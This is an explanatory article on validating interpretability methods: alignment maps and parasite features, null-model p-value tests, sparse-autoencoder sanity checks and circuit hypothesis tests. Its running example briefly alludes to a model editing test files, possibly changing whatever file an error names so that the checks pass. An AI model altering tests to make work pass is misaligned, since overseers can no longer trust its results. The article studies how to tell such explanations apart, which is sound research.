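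After the swap, the code combines the number for the carry from 18 + 11 with the other numbers from 27 + 64. No ordinary input has this code, so the map can convert it back into any activations the researcher chooses. The algorithm's answer, 81, can be worked out from the mixed code, so the map converts the code into activations that make the network output 81. Such activations exist by the third assumption, and there are uncountably many of them, so each mixed code can have its own and the map remains invertible. The proof repeats this layer by layer, using the spare units to keep track of earlier variables.

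Here the map carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only outputs the answer the map has selected. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. They point out that the theorem only shows that such a map exists. It doesn't show that a researcher could find the map by training, or that a map trained on some inputs would work on others.

### What trained maps can do

To find out, the team compared three kinds of alignment map. An identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so each variable has to correspond to a set of individual neurons. An orthogonal map rotates or reflects the activation space, so a variable can correspond to any set of directions at right angles. The most flexible maps were reversible residual networks (RevNets), neural networks designed to be invertible. A RevNet with more layers can represent more complicated maps.

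In their first task, a small network received four short lists of numbers and had to decide whether "are the first two lists equal?" and "are the last two equal?" had the same answer. One proposed algorithm computes both answers and then compares them. With orthogonal maps, IIA for this algorithm fell substantially in the network's third layer, which might suggest that the two answers are mainly available in earlier layers. With a RevNet, however, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex maps also reached more than 80% IIA on an untrained network with random weights.

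The flexible maps did not fit one algorithm, which copies the first list into a variable and does the rest in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. The first list seems to be present in the activations, so the researchers attribute this result to a RevNet that was too small, and a perfect map may exist but be hard to find.

The second task was indirect object identification, tested on Pythia, a suite of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

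Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the team used a RevNet to reach 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A model can therefore have high IIA while completely lacking the ability that the algorithm is supposed to explain.

Simpler maps became sufficient as the models learned. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model only began to master the task around step 3,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training. Orthogonal maps came close only for the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. Reporting the simplest map that works may therefore be more informative than reporting a single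 IIA figure.

An additional experiment on names gives the most useful result for a reviewer. In the main experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When the names were different too, even the complex maps failed on the randomly initialised model. On the fully trained model, RevNets still achieved perfect IIA, and orthogonal maps did reasonably well. The perfect score on the random model therefore seems to have depended on names that the map had already seen, which testing on new sentences alone didn't reveal.

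### Linearity as an assumption about networks

Orthogonal maps are linear, and most researchers who use causal abstraction use only linear maps. One defence of this restriction rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the empirical claim that a network encodes each variable along directions in activation space. If this is true, a map that needs complicated nonlinear steps to find a variable is probably computing something that the network doesn't.

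Sutter and colleagues have some sympathy for this view. Orthogonal maps followed the Pythia model's accuracy, which they say inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. Orthogonal maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's accuracy, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task.

There is also evidence that linear maps miss real variables. The 2025 paper cites work showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix. Some of this evidence fits a looser version of the hypothesis, in which a feature can occupy several dimensions as long as it still adds and scales like a vector. Other results, such as those on recurrent networks, are harder to reconcile with it.

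The paper's title refers to this dilemma. A linear map may miss what the network represents, while a flexible one may supply structure that the network lacks. The team advises deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity. They offer no rule for how much accuracy justifies how much complexity, and note that the earlier debate about probes never settled this either.

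### Parasite features

The 2026 paper on parasite features shows that restricting the map to linear functions doesn't solve the problem. It starts with a thought experiment that adds one neuron to an ordinary English language model. The neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs don't change. The same layer also contains a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

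Now consider an absurd algorithm in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The model clearly doesn't follow it. But a linear map can read the difference between two inputs along one direction and write it along another:

new activations = base activations + (difference between source and base along r) × w

Here r is the direction the map reads from and w is the direction it writes to. Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for both, where negative values mean singular. If the source is "woman" and the base is "man", the gender neuron's values differ by 2. A map that doubles this difference and adds it to the verb direction changes the verb value from −1 to 3, so the model outputs "are". The swap succeeds, although the gender neuron has no effect in the model's own processing.

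Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs, with a causally unrelated steering direction, which changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always do this under three conditions:

- Along the discriminative direction, the two classes of input lie on opposite sides of zero, each by more than a margin δ_disc.
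- Along the steering direction, activations above δ_steer give one output and activations below −δ_steer give the other.
- The two directions are not parallel, and the classes are compact enough and far enough apart.

The last condition ensures that the map can amplify differences by a suitable factor k:

(ε_max + δ_steer) ÷ (2 × δ_disc) < k < ε_gap ÷ ε_spread

In this formula, ε_max is the greatest distance of any ordinary activation from zero along the steering direction, and ε_gap is the smallest distance from an ordinary activation to a steering threshold. ε_spread is the largest difference within a class along the discriminative direction. If k is above the lower limit, a swap between classes always moves the activation far enough to change the output. If k is below the upper limit, a swap within a class never moves it across a threshold.

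Rotations are more restricted because they must read and write along the same direction. In the example, the best compromise is a direction halfway between gender and verb number, which passes on only half the difference. The value along the verb direction would move from −1 to 0, which isn't enough for the swap to succeed. If the gender neuron had values of −3 and +3, the value along the verb direction would move to 2 and the swap would succeed. A second theorem shows that rotations can also find parasite features, under stricter conditions.

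Both proofs also require the network's ordinary outputs to match the algorithm's, though the theorems don't list this condition. The gender example doesn't meet it, because an English model outputs "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". So when the team tested the example on real models, they trained the map to leave the verb unchanged in swaps between subjects of the same gender.

These tests used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations, applies a linear function to two of the resulting coordinates, and swaps one of them. On Pythia-1B, this map made subject gender control verb number more strongly than a rotation did. On Qwen2-1.5B, in the best layer, it raised the odds of the intended verb form relative to the other by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation. On GPT-2 Medium, the two did about equally well (factors of 12 and 13),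 so the extra flexibility wasn't necessary there.

### The carry in Llama 3.1 8B

That parasite feature is harmless because nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number. The carry is more worrying because a published benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested it as a variable a model might really use. Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99% of two-digit additions, but researchers could not find the carry in it with rotations. Sutter and colleagues got swaps like the one from 91 to 81 to work by using the slightly more flexible map.

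They then removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found, at layer 20, and tested the model on addition again. Its accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% when intact. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces instead gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The map's subspace seems to matter slightly more than a random one, but far less than the carry should. About 45% of pairs of ones digits add up to more than 9, so a model that never carried would get almost half of the sums wrong.

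This is good but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't depend on that subspace at layer 20, because language models can compensate for missing components, as the paper acknowledges. The model could also represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps nonlinearly, in which case the algorithm might be right even though this map does not capture the variable.

In a further, more persuasive experiment, the researchers kept the same distinction between inputs with and without a carry, but trained maps to change the answer by an amount other than 10. For example, if the amount is 3, switching off the carry in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88. No sensible method of addition works like this. Yet for every amount from 1 to 9, the map succeeded in at least 96.6% of swaps.

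This works like a control task for an alignment map. It shows that success with 10 is weak evidence, since the same kind of map succeeds with amounts that have nothing to do with carrying. It doesn't prove that the version with 10 is parasitic, because a map could use a real carry variable for either purpose.

Testing on new words doesn't expose every parasite feature. In another task, the team gave Llama sentences of the form "The X was Y and Z", where X was a kind of food or entertainment and the adjectives were both positive or both negative. They trained a map to make the topic control the model's sentiment label. On nouns and adjectives not used in training, the map still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The earlier experiment with new names exposed a map that had memorised individual names. This map transfers to new words because it uses a general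 distinction between food and entertainment, which the model does represent.

This matters because generalisation is a common answer to the 2025 theorem. The paper presenting the theorem also proposes this answer, and *Parasite Features* names Geiger, Harding and Icard among the researchers who emphasise robustness and generalisation. Failure on new inputs is a reason to doubt a map, but a map that works on them may still join two unrelated directions.

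### A geometric check

Sutter and colleagues recommend checking where ordinary inputs lie relative to the outputs the map can produce. Their map works in two dimensions, so they can plot this. They choose points throughout the space, move a random prompt's activations to each one, and record how the output changes. They then mark where the prompts lie without any intervention.

If a feature is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the network reaches its output, each class of prompt should lie in the region that produces that class's output. For example, singular subjects should lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and likewise for plurals. The direction that separates the inputs then also changes the output. The team found this pattern for ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B.

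The plots for gender and for the carry looked different. The two classes of prompt were clearly separated along one diagonal, but both lay in the area where the output didn't change. To change the output, the researchers had to move the activations along the other diagonal. The inputs therefore differed along one direction and the outputs along another, and only the map connected the two.

The check is easy to apply, and it exposes a problem that a single IIA figure does not show. However, the team demonstrated it on only one faithful feature. A right angle between the two directions is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to be parasitic, because unrelated directions can be at other angles and a network might use separate directions to detect a property and to act on it. The paper's definition requires the two directions to be "causally independent", a term it explicitly uses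 informally.

### Whether these effects are illusions

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) had already described a narrower version of the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* In the indirect-object task, they found a direction in one layer that seemed to control which name a model would choose. Copying the activations along this direction from one prompt to another reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Copying the layer's entire activation, which includes that direction, increased the preference slightly, by 8%.

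Makelov and colleagues explain this by splitting the direction into two parts. One part differs between prompts but doesn't affect the rest of the network. The other can affect the output but is dormant, meaning it hardly varies between prompts. Copying along the combined direction uses the difference in the first part to activate the second. When the researcher copies the whole activation, the dormant part keeps a normal value and the output barely changes. They call the apparent control an interpretability illusion.

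Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 reply. Atticus Geiger, one of the main developers of causal abstraction for neural networks, is an author of both papers. As *Parasite Features* summarises the reply, a variable that the network uses need not be at right angles to everything that later layers ignore. Intervening on such a variable may therefore also change parts that have no effect, but that doesn't make the variable an illusion. Sutter and colleagues also report the reply's argument that the answer depends on the definition of causality.

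Comparing the effect of copying one direction with that of copying the whole activation can't show whether the direction is genuine. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues validated as genuine also had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at the same site. Checking whether the intervention makes an unusually large change doesn't help either. Copying along a single direction never changes the activations by more than the full difference between the two inputs, so a swap can activate a dormant pathway without looking extreme.

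Wu and colleagues seem right that an intervention isn't necessarily misleading just because part of it falls on something the network ignores. Their reply is weaker against parasite features, which don't need an ignored or dormant direction. For example, a language model represents and uses both the topic of a sentence and its sentiment, but the map is misleading if it connects them when the model doesn't.

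The reply is stronger for the carry, because carrying and the tens digit are related in addition. A network could plausibly detect a carry along one direction and adjust the answer along another. A researcher who claims that a network does this should train the same kind of map on an absurd amount, such as 3, and report both accuracies. If the two are about equal, she needs evidence other than IIA that the network itself makes the connection.

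## Comparing the result with networks that have nothing to find

A researcher who trains an alignment map on an absurd quantity is testing a different claim on the same network. She can also test the original claim by running her whole method on a network that she knows lacks the mechanism. If the method returns an equally good explanation there, the original score is weak evidence for the mechanism.

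The dead-salmon scan was a test of this kind. The researchers asked the fish to judge the emotions of the people in the photographs. Since a dead fish can't do this, the response that the scan seemed to show had to be an error in the analysis, which hadn't corrected for the number of statistical tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect in a version of BERT, an early Google language model, with random weights. The input was 300 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Some components of the activations correlated with the labels at the usual 5% threshold, and a simple probe predicted the labels better than chance. According to the paper, the correlations should disappear after a correction for multiple tests, as in the salmon scan. Cases are harder when a score is far above chance but no higher than the same method gets on a random network.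 A correction doesn't help with these because the score really is above chance.

### Null models and the p-value

A system that lacks the mechanism, analysed by the same method for comparison, is called a null model. The test has four steps.

1. Choose a kind of null model and a score, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data.
2. Run the method on the real network and record the score.
3. Draw B null models at random. Run the whole method again on each, including any training, and record the scores.
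4. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of nulls that score at least as high as the real network) ÷ (B + 1)

If a researcher draws 20 nulls and none reaches the real network's score, p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one null reaches that score, p = 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. With 100 nulls, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 even if four nulls reach the score.

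The formula adds 1 to count the real network as one of the draws. If the real network were no different from the nulls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it would come first one time in 21. The test is therefore valid for any B, and a larger B gives finer resolution and more power.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. A probe trained on the real network will usually fail on a random one because the activations are different. The comparison is fair only if each null network gets its own probe, tuned with the same effort.

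The choice of null network also matters. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and then passes the embeddings through a stack of blocks. Researchers can randomise the whole transformer or only part of it.

| Null model | What the researcher keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and inputs | Does the score depend on anything the network learned? |
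| Some blocks random | Embeddings and the other blocks | Does the score depend on what those blocks learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Does the score depend on particular neurons or directions? |
| Labels shuffled | Network and activations | Are the labels related to the activations at all? |
| Partly trained network | Architecture and early training | Does the score depend on what the network learned later? |

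Some nulls are useless for some methods. Rotating the activations doesn't change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate too. Rotation is a sensible null, however, for the claim that a single neuron stands for a concept. Shuffled labels are the easiest null to beat, because a probe will beat it if the activations preserve any clue to the label that was already in the text.

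Running this comparison for a probe need not take much compute. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, rotations, reset blocks and shuffled labels each take a single run of the network or less. Methods that train a large model of their own, such as sparse autoencoders, take much more compute to repeat 20 times.

### Three probes tested against random networks

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 nulls for each.

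The first task was predicting whether a film review is positive or negative. The researchers trained linear probes on each layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences and averaging the activations over each sentence. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But when the researchers trained the same probes on copies of BERT with random weights, the test detected no difference between any layer of the real model and the random copies.

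Probes trained on 500 sentences to identify parts of speech were most accurate in BERT's middle layers, as in earlier work, and only those layers scored significantly above the random copies. Even there, the advantage over the random copies was much smaller than the advantage over always guessing the most common label.

The third task came from a study of whether language models contain "world models". The probe predicted a place's latitude and longitude from Pythia-160M's activations on the place's name. This time the nulls had random blocks but kept the trained embeddings. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts.

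The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, before any block had processed the name. After the random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. So training the blocks added something, but much of what the probe found was already in the embeddings. A researcher who compared the probe only with random guessing would have credited all of it to the model's processing.

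The improvement was slight but still equal to many standard deviations, because the random networks' scores varied very little. A p-value can't show either figure, since with 100 random networks it can't go below 0.0099. Researchers should also report the size of the difference.

The information may still be present when a result fails this test. A network with random weights still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn that "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews. The paper makes this point about parts of speech. A probe can largely read them from the token embeddings, and that information survives a pass through random layers. The relevant quantity is how much the trained network adds to what a probe can already learn from a random one.

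Failing this comparison also does not show that training added nothing. On the sentiment task, BERT's later layers had a clear upward trend in their advantage over the random copies, and a larger sample might have distinguished them from the copies.

In the test-editing case, suppose contradictory test files are usually one line longer than consistent ones. A probe on a random network could use this difference to match the accuracy of the probe on the real model. The real model might still recognise the contradiction, but the probe's accuracy would be no evidence of it. A more useful test would be to make the files equally long and run both probes again, because the probe on the random network could no longer rely on length.

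### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they redrew every weight matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained one. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and redrew the rest. They also used Pythia's published weights from before training.

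For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 features, had a language model describe them, and scored how well the descriptions predicted where each feature was active. The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model and were easier to tell apart in the smallest models. Several measures of reconstruction were also similar for the two versions in many settings.

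As a further control, the team replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random numbers, so that the same word never had the same embedding twice. Description scores dropped to near chance. The scores therefore do measure something, but an untrained network can have it too.

A little algebra shows one way this could happen. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few features:

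x = Dz

Here z lists the strength of each feature, with most entries zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces:

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but the strengths in z have not, so an autoencoder can still find the same sparse features. Real layers aren't purely linear, but in small simulations the team found that random nonlinear networks could also preserve this structure, and perhaps add to it. They leave open whether preserving or adding structure explains the results in transformers.

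A feature that responds to one particular word in a random network may describe that network accurately, but this does not show that the network learned the feature.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained models from randomised ones. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of the trained models, while most features in the randomised models stayed tied to one or a few. A feature that responds to many different words for the same idea is better evidence of learning than a feature for one word, although the team cautions that this spread is not a direct measure of abstraction. Their control with random embeddings also had a high spread, so a high value alone isn't enough to show learning.

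Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title emphasizes the metrics.

### Testing sparse autoencoders on known features

Comparing with a random transformer shows whether a score depends on what the language model learned, but not whether the autoencoder has found the right features in a model that has them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the latter in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, starting with artificial data, where they knew the right features.

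They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated these as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four autoencoder designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and TopK) and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 0 if the autoencoder does no better than always predicting the average activation, and 1 if reconstruction is perfect.

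In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

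The distribution of the features helps explain how both figures can be true. In the distribution the team used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct most of the data while missing nearly all the rare features. This matters for safety research, where the features of interest, such as one for deception, may be rare.

TopK succeeded in the simpler version, so the task was solvable even though the other designs failed. But the artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in real networks. The team argues that realistic data would be harder. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true features.

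### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

The second half of the paper uses real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B from Google. Nobody knows the true features there, so the team instead limited what the autoencoder could learn. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. The team trained three restricted versions:

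- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns as usual.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when each feature is active are random and stay fixed, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

In its headline results, the paper compares these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on three tests. The interpretability test measures how accurately a language model can predict whether a feature is active from the feature's description. The baselines score 0.87 and the trained autoencoders 0.90. On probing with the single most relevant feature, the baselines score 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. The causal editing test measures whether changing the features can make the model say, for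 example, that Paris is in Japan, without changing what it says about the language spoken there. The baselines score 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72.

These figures make the baselines look stronger than any single baseline is, because the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. The table gives the results for the BatchTopK design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three random seeds.

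| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

No baseline matches the trained autoencoder in every column. Across all the models, layers and designs in the paper's appendix, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three seeds, so the non-significant results are weak evidence that the versions are equal.

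The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. The team calculates that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given true feature, but it doesn't need to start that close. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still move far enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in Gemma's space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 reflects a great deal of learning. The frozen decoder is a cleaner test of whether learned directions matter, and it did much worse than the trained version on editing.

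The editing score also needs careful interpretation, because an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. The score averages whether the targeted fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained autoencoders on that model scored only about 0.53, so the near-equal scores mostly show that neither kind of autoencoder edits well there.

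The interpretability result is harder to dismiss. The soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.88 in the detailed results, and about 30% of features scored above 0.7 even with a frozen encoder. The single-feature probing scores are also close. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some features in a dictionary of tens of thousands will match a given concept by chance.

They describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders as such. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each metric separately. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one high-end processor, so three baselines with three seeds each would take about four and a half days, and the p-value test with 20 nulls would take about ten days.

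### Simple methods as a baseline

An autoencoder might beat every random baseline and still be no more useful than a simpler tool. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), the evaluation that Peng and colleagues cite.

The team compared probes on an autoencoder's features with five ordinary methods applied to the activations, including logistic regression. To avoid choosing the best method after seeing the test results, they imagined a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and measures it on test data. They asked whether this practitioner does better when the options include autoencoder probes.

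With plenty of balanced data, she would choose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and her overall results would get slightly worse. Autoencoder probes also gave no meaningful improvement with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where the team had expected them to help. When the test data differed from the training data, they often did worse than logistic regression. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French.

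The paper also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look successful. On 60 tasks, the team let the autoencoder probes use every token, while the ordinary probes used only the last one. The autoencoder probes won 19.6% of the time. Their win rate fell to 8.7% after the team gave the ordinary probes a good way to use every token too.

Kantamneni and colleagues note that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a model's true features might offer little advantage over ordinary probes. Their study is therefore stronger evidence against using autoencoders as classifiers than against the features themselves.

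### How far these results count against sparse autoencoders

Heap and colleagues cite two earlier results that favour autoencoders. Autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess than in random ones. In one-layer language models, description scores distinguished trained from random networks well.

Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because words are already sparse and closely tied to concepts, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse. This seems plausible, and it means that in chess a random network has less structure in its input to pass on. If so, the best concepts for testing an autoencoder are those that a reader can't infer from individual words.

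Kantamneni and colleagues also found some support for Peng and colleagues' view that autoencoders are useful for discovering the unexpected. One feature led them to suspect that many labels in a well-known grammar dataset were wrong, and the feature was more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled examples. But logistic regression could also have revealed the problem.

The evidence is strong that good reconstruction and readable descriptions don't establish that a feature is real. The evidence that trained autoencoders find nothing real is much weaker, since they usually beat the frozen baselines. A researcher who uses a particular feature to explain a model needs evidence about that feature, which an average over the dictionary can't provide.

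### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

For circuits, researchers can keep the trained network and randomise the choice of components. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested four circuits that other researchers had found in small transformers:

- The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern, such as completing "Durs" as "Dursley" when the name has appeared before.
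- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- The indirect-object circuit completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi.
- The greater-than circuit predicts a later year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19".

The team built each random circuit by tracing random paths from the network's input to its output until the circuit had enough connections. In the sufficiency test, they drew 100 random circuits and counted how many the candidate beat at reproducing the model's behaviour. To pass, the candidate had to be significantly better than 90% of random circuits, which meant beating at least 96 of the 100. In the partial necessity test, they removed the candidate from the network and compared the damage with that from removing a random circuit of the same size.

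They also applied three stricter tests that don't use random circuits. These check whether the circuit performs as well as the full model, whether the network loses all ability to do the task when the circuit is removed, and whether every connection in the circuit is needed.

| Circuit | As good as the full model | Rest of network useless without it | No unnecessary connections | Beats random circuits of this size | Removal hurts more than removing a random circuit |
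|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | No | Yes | Yes | 30% of the model | Yes |
| Docstring | No | No | Yes | 30% of the model | No |
| Indirect object | No | No | No | 90% of the model | Yes |
| Greater-than | No | No | No | 90% of the model | Yes |

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits that contained 90% of the model, yet they failed all three strict tests. The team could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections without making it less faithful. Beating random circuits is therefore a low standard. Two circuits that researchers built into transformers by hand passed all the strict tests, which suggests that it is possible to pass them.

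Two of the strict tests are lenient in another way. They assume that the circuit is as good as the full model, or that the rest of the network is useless without it, and fail the circuit only if the data contradict this, so a circuit can pass more easily when the dataset is small or noisy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

In the removal test for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the candidate circuit. This happened when the team replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

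Comparing candidate circuits with random ones has a more basic limit, which is that only the candidates came from a search. A careful search could find a circuit that beats random circuits even in a network with no mechanism for the task, because the search can exploit accidents in the data. To rule this out, a researcher would have to repeat the search on null networks, as the p-value test requires.

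### What passing leaves open

A low p-value is evidence against the particular null the researcher chose, and some nulls are easy to reject. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained networks more than Pythia did before training. The team suspects this is because they matched the scale of the redrawn weights to that of the trained ones. If they had compared the trained networks only with Pythia before training, autoencoders would have seemed better at detecting what a model had learned.

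A fully random network also differs from a trained one in almost every respect, and can't write a sentence or repair code. If a probe for contradictory tests does better on the trained model, this may be because that model has learned something about code in general rather than about contradictions. A model trained on code that still can't recognise contradictions would be a more informative null, and an early checkpoint may provide one.

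Passing this comparison also doesn't show that the network uses what the method found. The experiment with place names included no intervention to test this. Even an intervention can mislead if the method is as flexible as the alignment maps that worked on random networks.

Finally, the test compares different networks, while the competing explanations of an edited test file are all about the same network. "The model recognised a faulty test" and "the model changes whatever file the error message names" both describe something the model could have learned in training. Each explanation could beat all 20 nulls, with p = 0.048, and the researcher would be no closer to choosing between them.

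## Looking for other explanations that fit equally well

Several explanations of the same network could all beat the null models, so a researcher who has found one has to search for others that do as well, and decide what to conclude if she finds any.

### A network with two sufficient pathways

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network small enough to check by hand. Its input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two components, A and B, each copy the input. The output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X.

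There are four candidate circuits: neither component, A alone, B alone, and both. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every component outside it to 0 and compares the output with that of the intact network. With A alone, B is 0 and the output equals A, which equals X, so the circuit is always right. The same is true of B alone. The circuit with both components is the whole network. The circuit with neither always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1, so its error is p.

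Three of the four circuits fit perfectly. More data can't separate them, because only two inputs exist and all three circuits give the same output on each. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the full one but leaves a tie between A alone and B alone.

The researcher can tell the circuits apart by setting A and B by hand. If she sets A to 1, the network outputs 1 even when X is 0. The circuit with B alone ignores A and still outputs X, so it is wrong when X is 0. The table gives each circuit's error on five questions.

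| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | p | p | 1 | p | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | p | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| B alone | 0 | 0 | 1 − p | p | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the full circuit answers every question correctly. If the five questions have equal weight, A alone and B alone each have a risk of 0.2 for any p. Setting A to 1 is an interchange intervention, like the carry swap in the addition example, because it gives A the value it would have on another input.

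The network also shows why removing one component at a time can mislead. Setting A to 0 doesn't change the output, because B still carries the input, and setting B to 0 doesn't change it either, because A does. A researcher who ran only those two experiments might conclude that neither component matters. To see their effect, she would have to set both to 0. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of components grows, since 20 components have more than a million combinations.

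### Why asking fewer questions doesn't help

Dropping questions can't make an explanation unique when at least one candidate answers every question correctly, because that candidate also answers any subset of the questions correctly, as does every other candidate that got them all right. In the table, dropping the four interventions raises the number of perfect circuits from one to three.

This argument fails if no candidate is perfect. Suppose the researcher leaves the full circuit off her list and considers only A alone and B alone, which tie at 0.2. She then drops the two questions that A alone gets wrong, "A set to 0" and "B set to 1". A alone gets all three remaining questions right, and B alone doesn't. She now has a unique explanation with a perfect score, but it leaves out half of the mechanism. Readers can catch this only if she reports the questions she dropped.

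### Loose candidate sets and redundant networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies underspecification as one of two sources of ties. Underspecification means that the set of candidate explanations is so broad that several fit the data equally well. It mainly affects methods that only predict, such as the flexible probe that could recognise projects instead of contradictions. Researchers can address it by restricting the candidates, for instance by limiting the probe's capacity. With the unrestricted alignment maps described earlier, no number of swaps helps, so the researcher has to restrict the map.

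Overdetermination means that the network contains several pathways, each of which is enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects causal methods, such as ablation and circuit discovery. The remedy is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions. Restricting the candidate explanations can make the problem worse, because it may select one pathway and hide the others.

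The interventions to try were obvious in the two-pathway network. According to the paper, finding them in a large network is an open problem, because a redundant pathway may operate only in some contexts.

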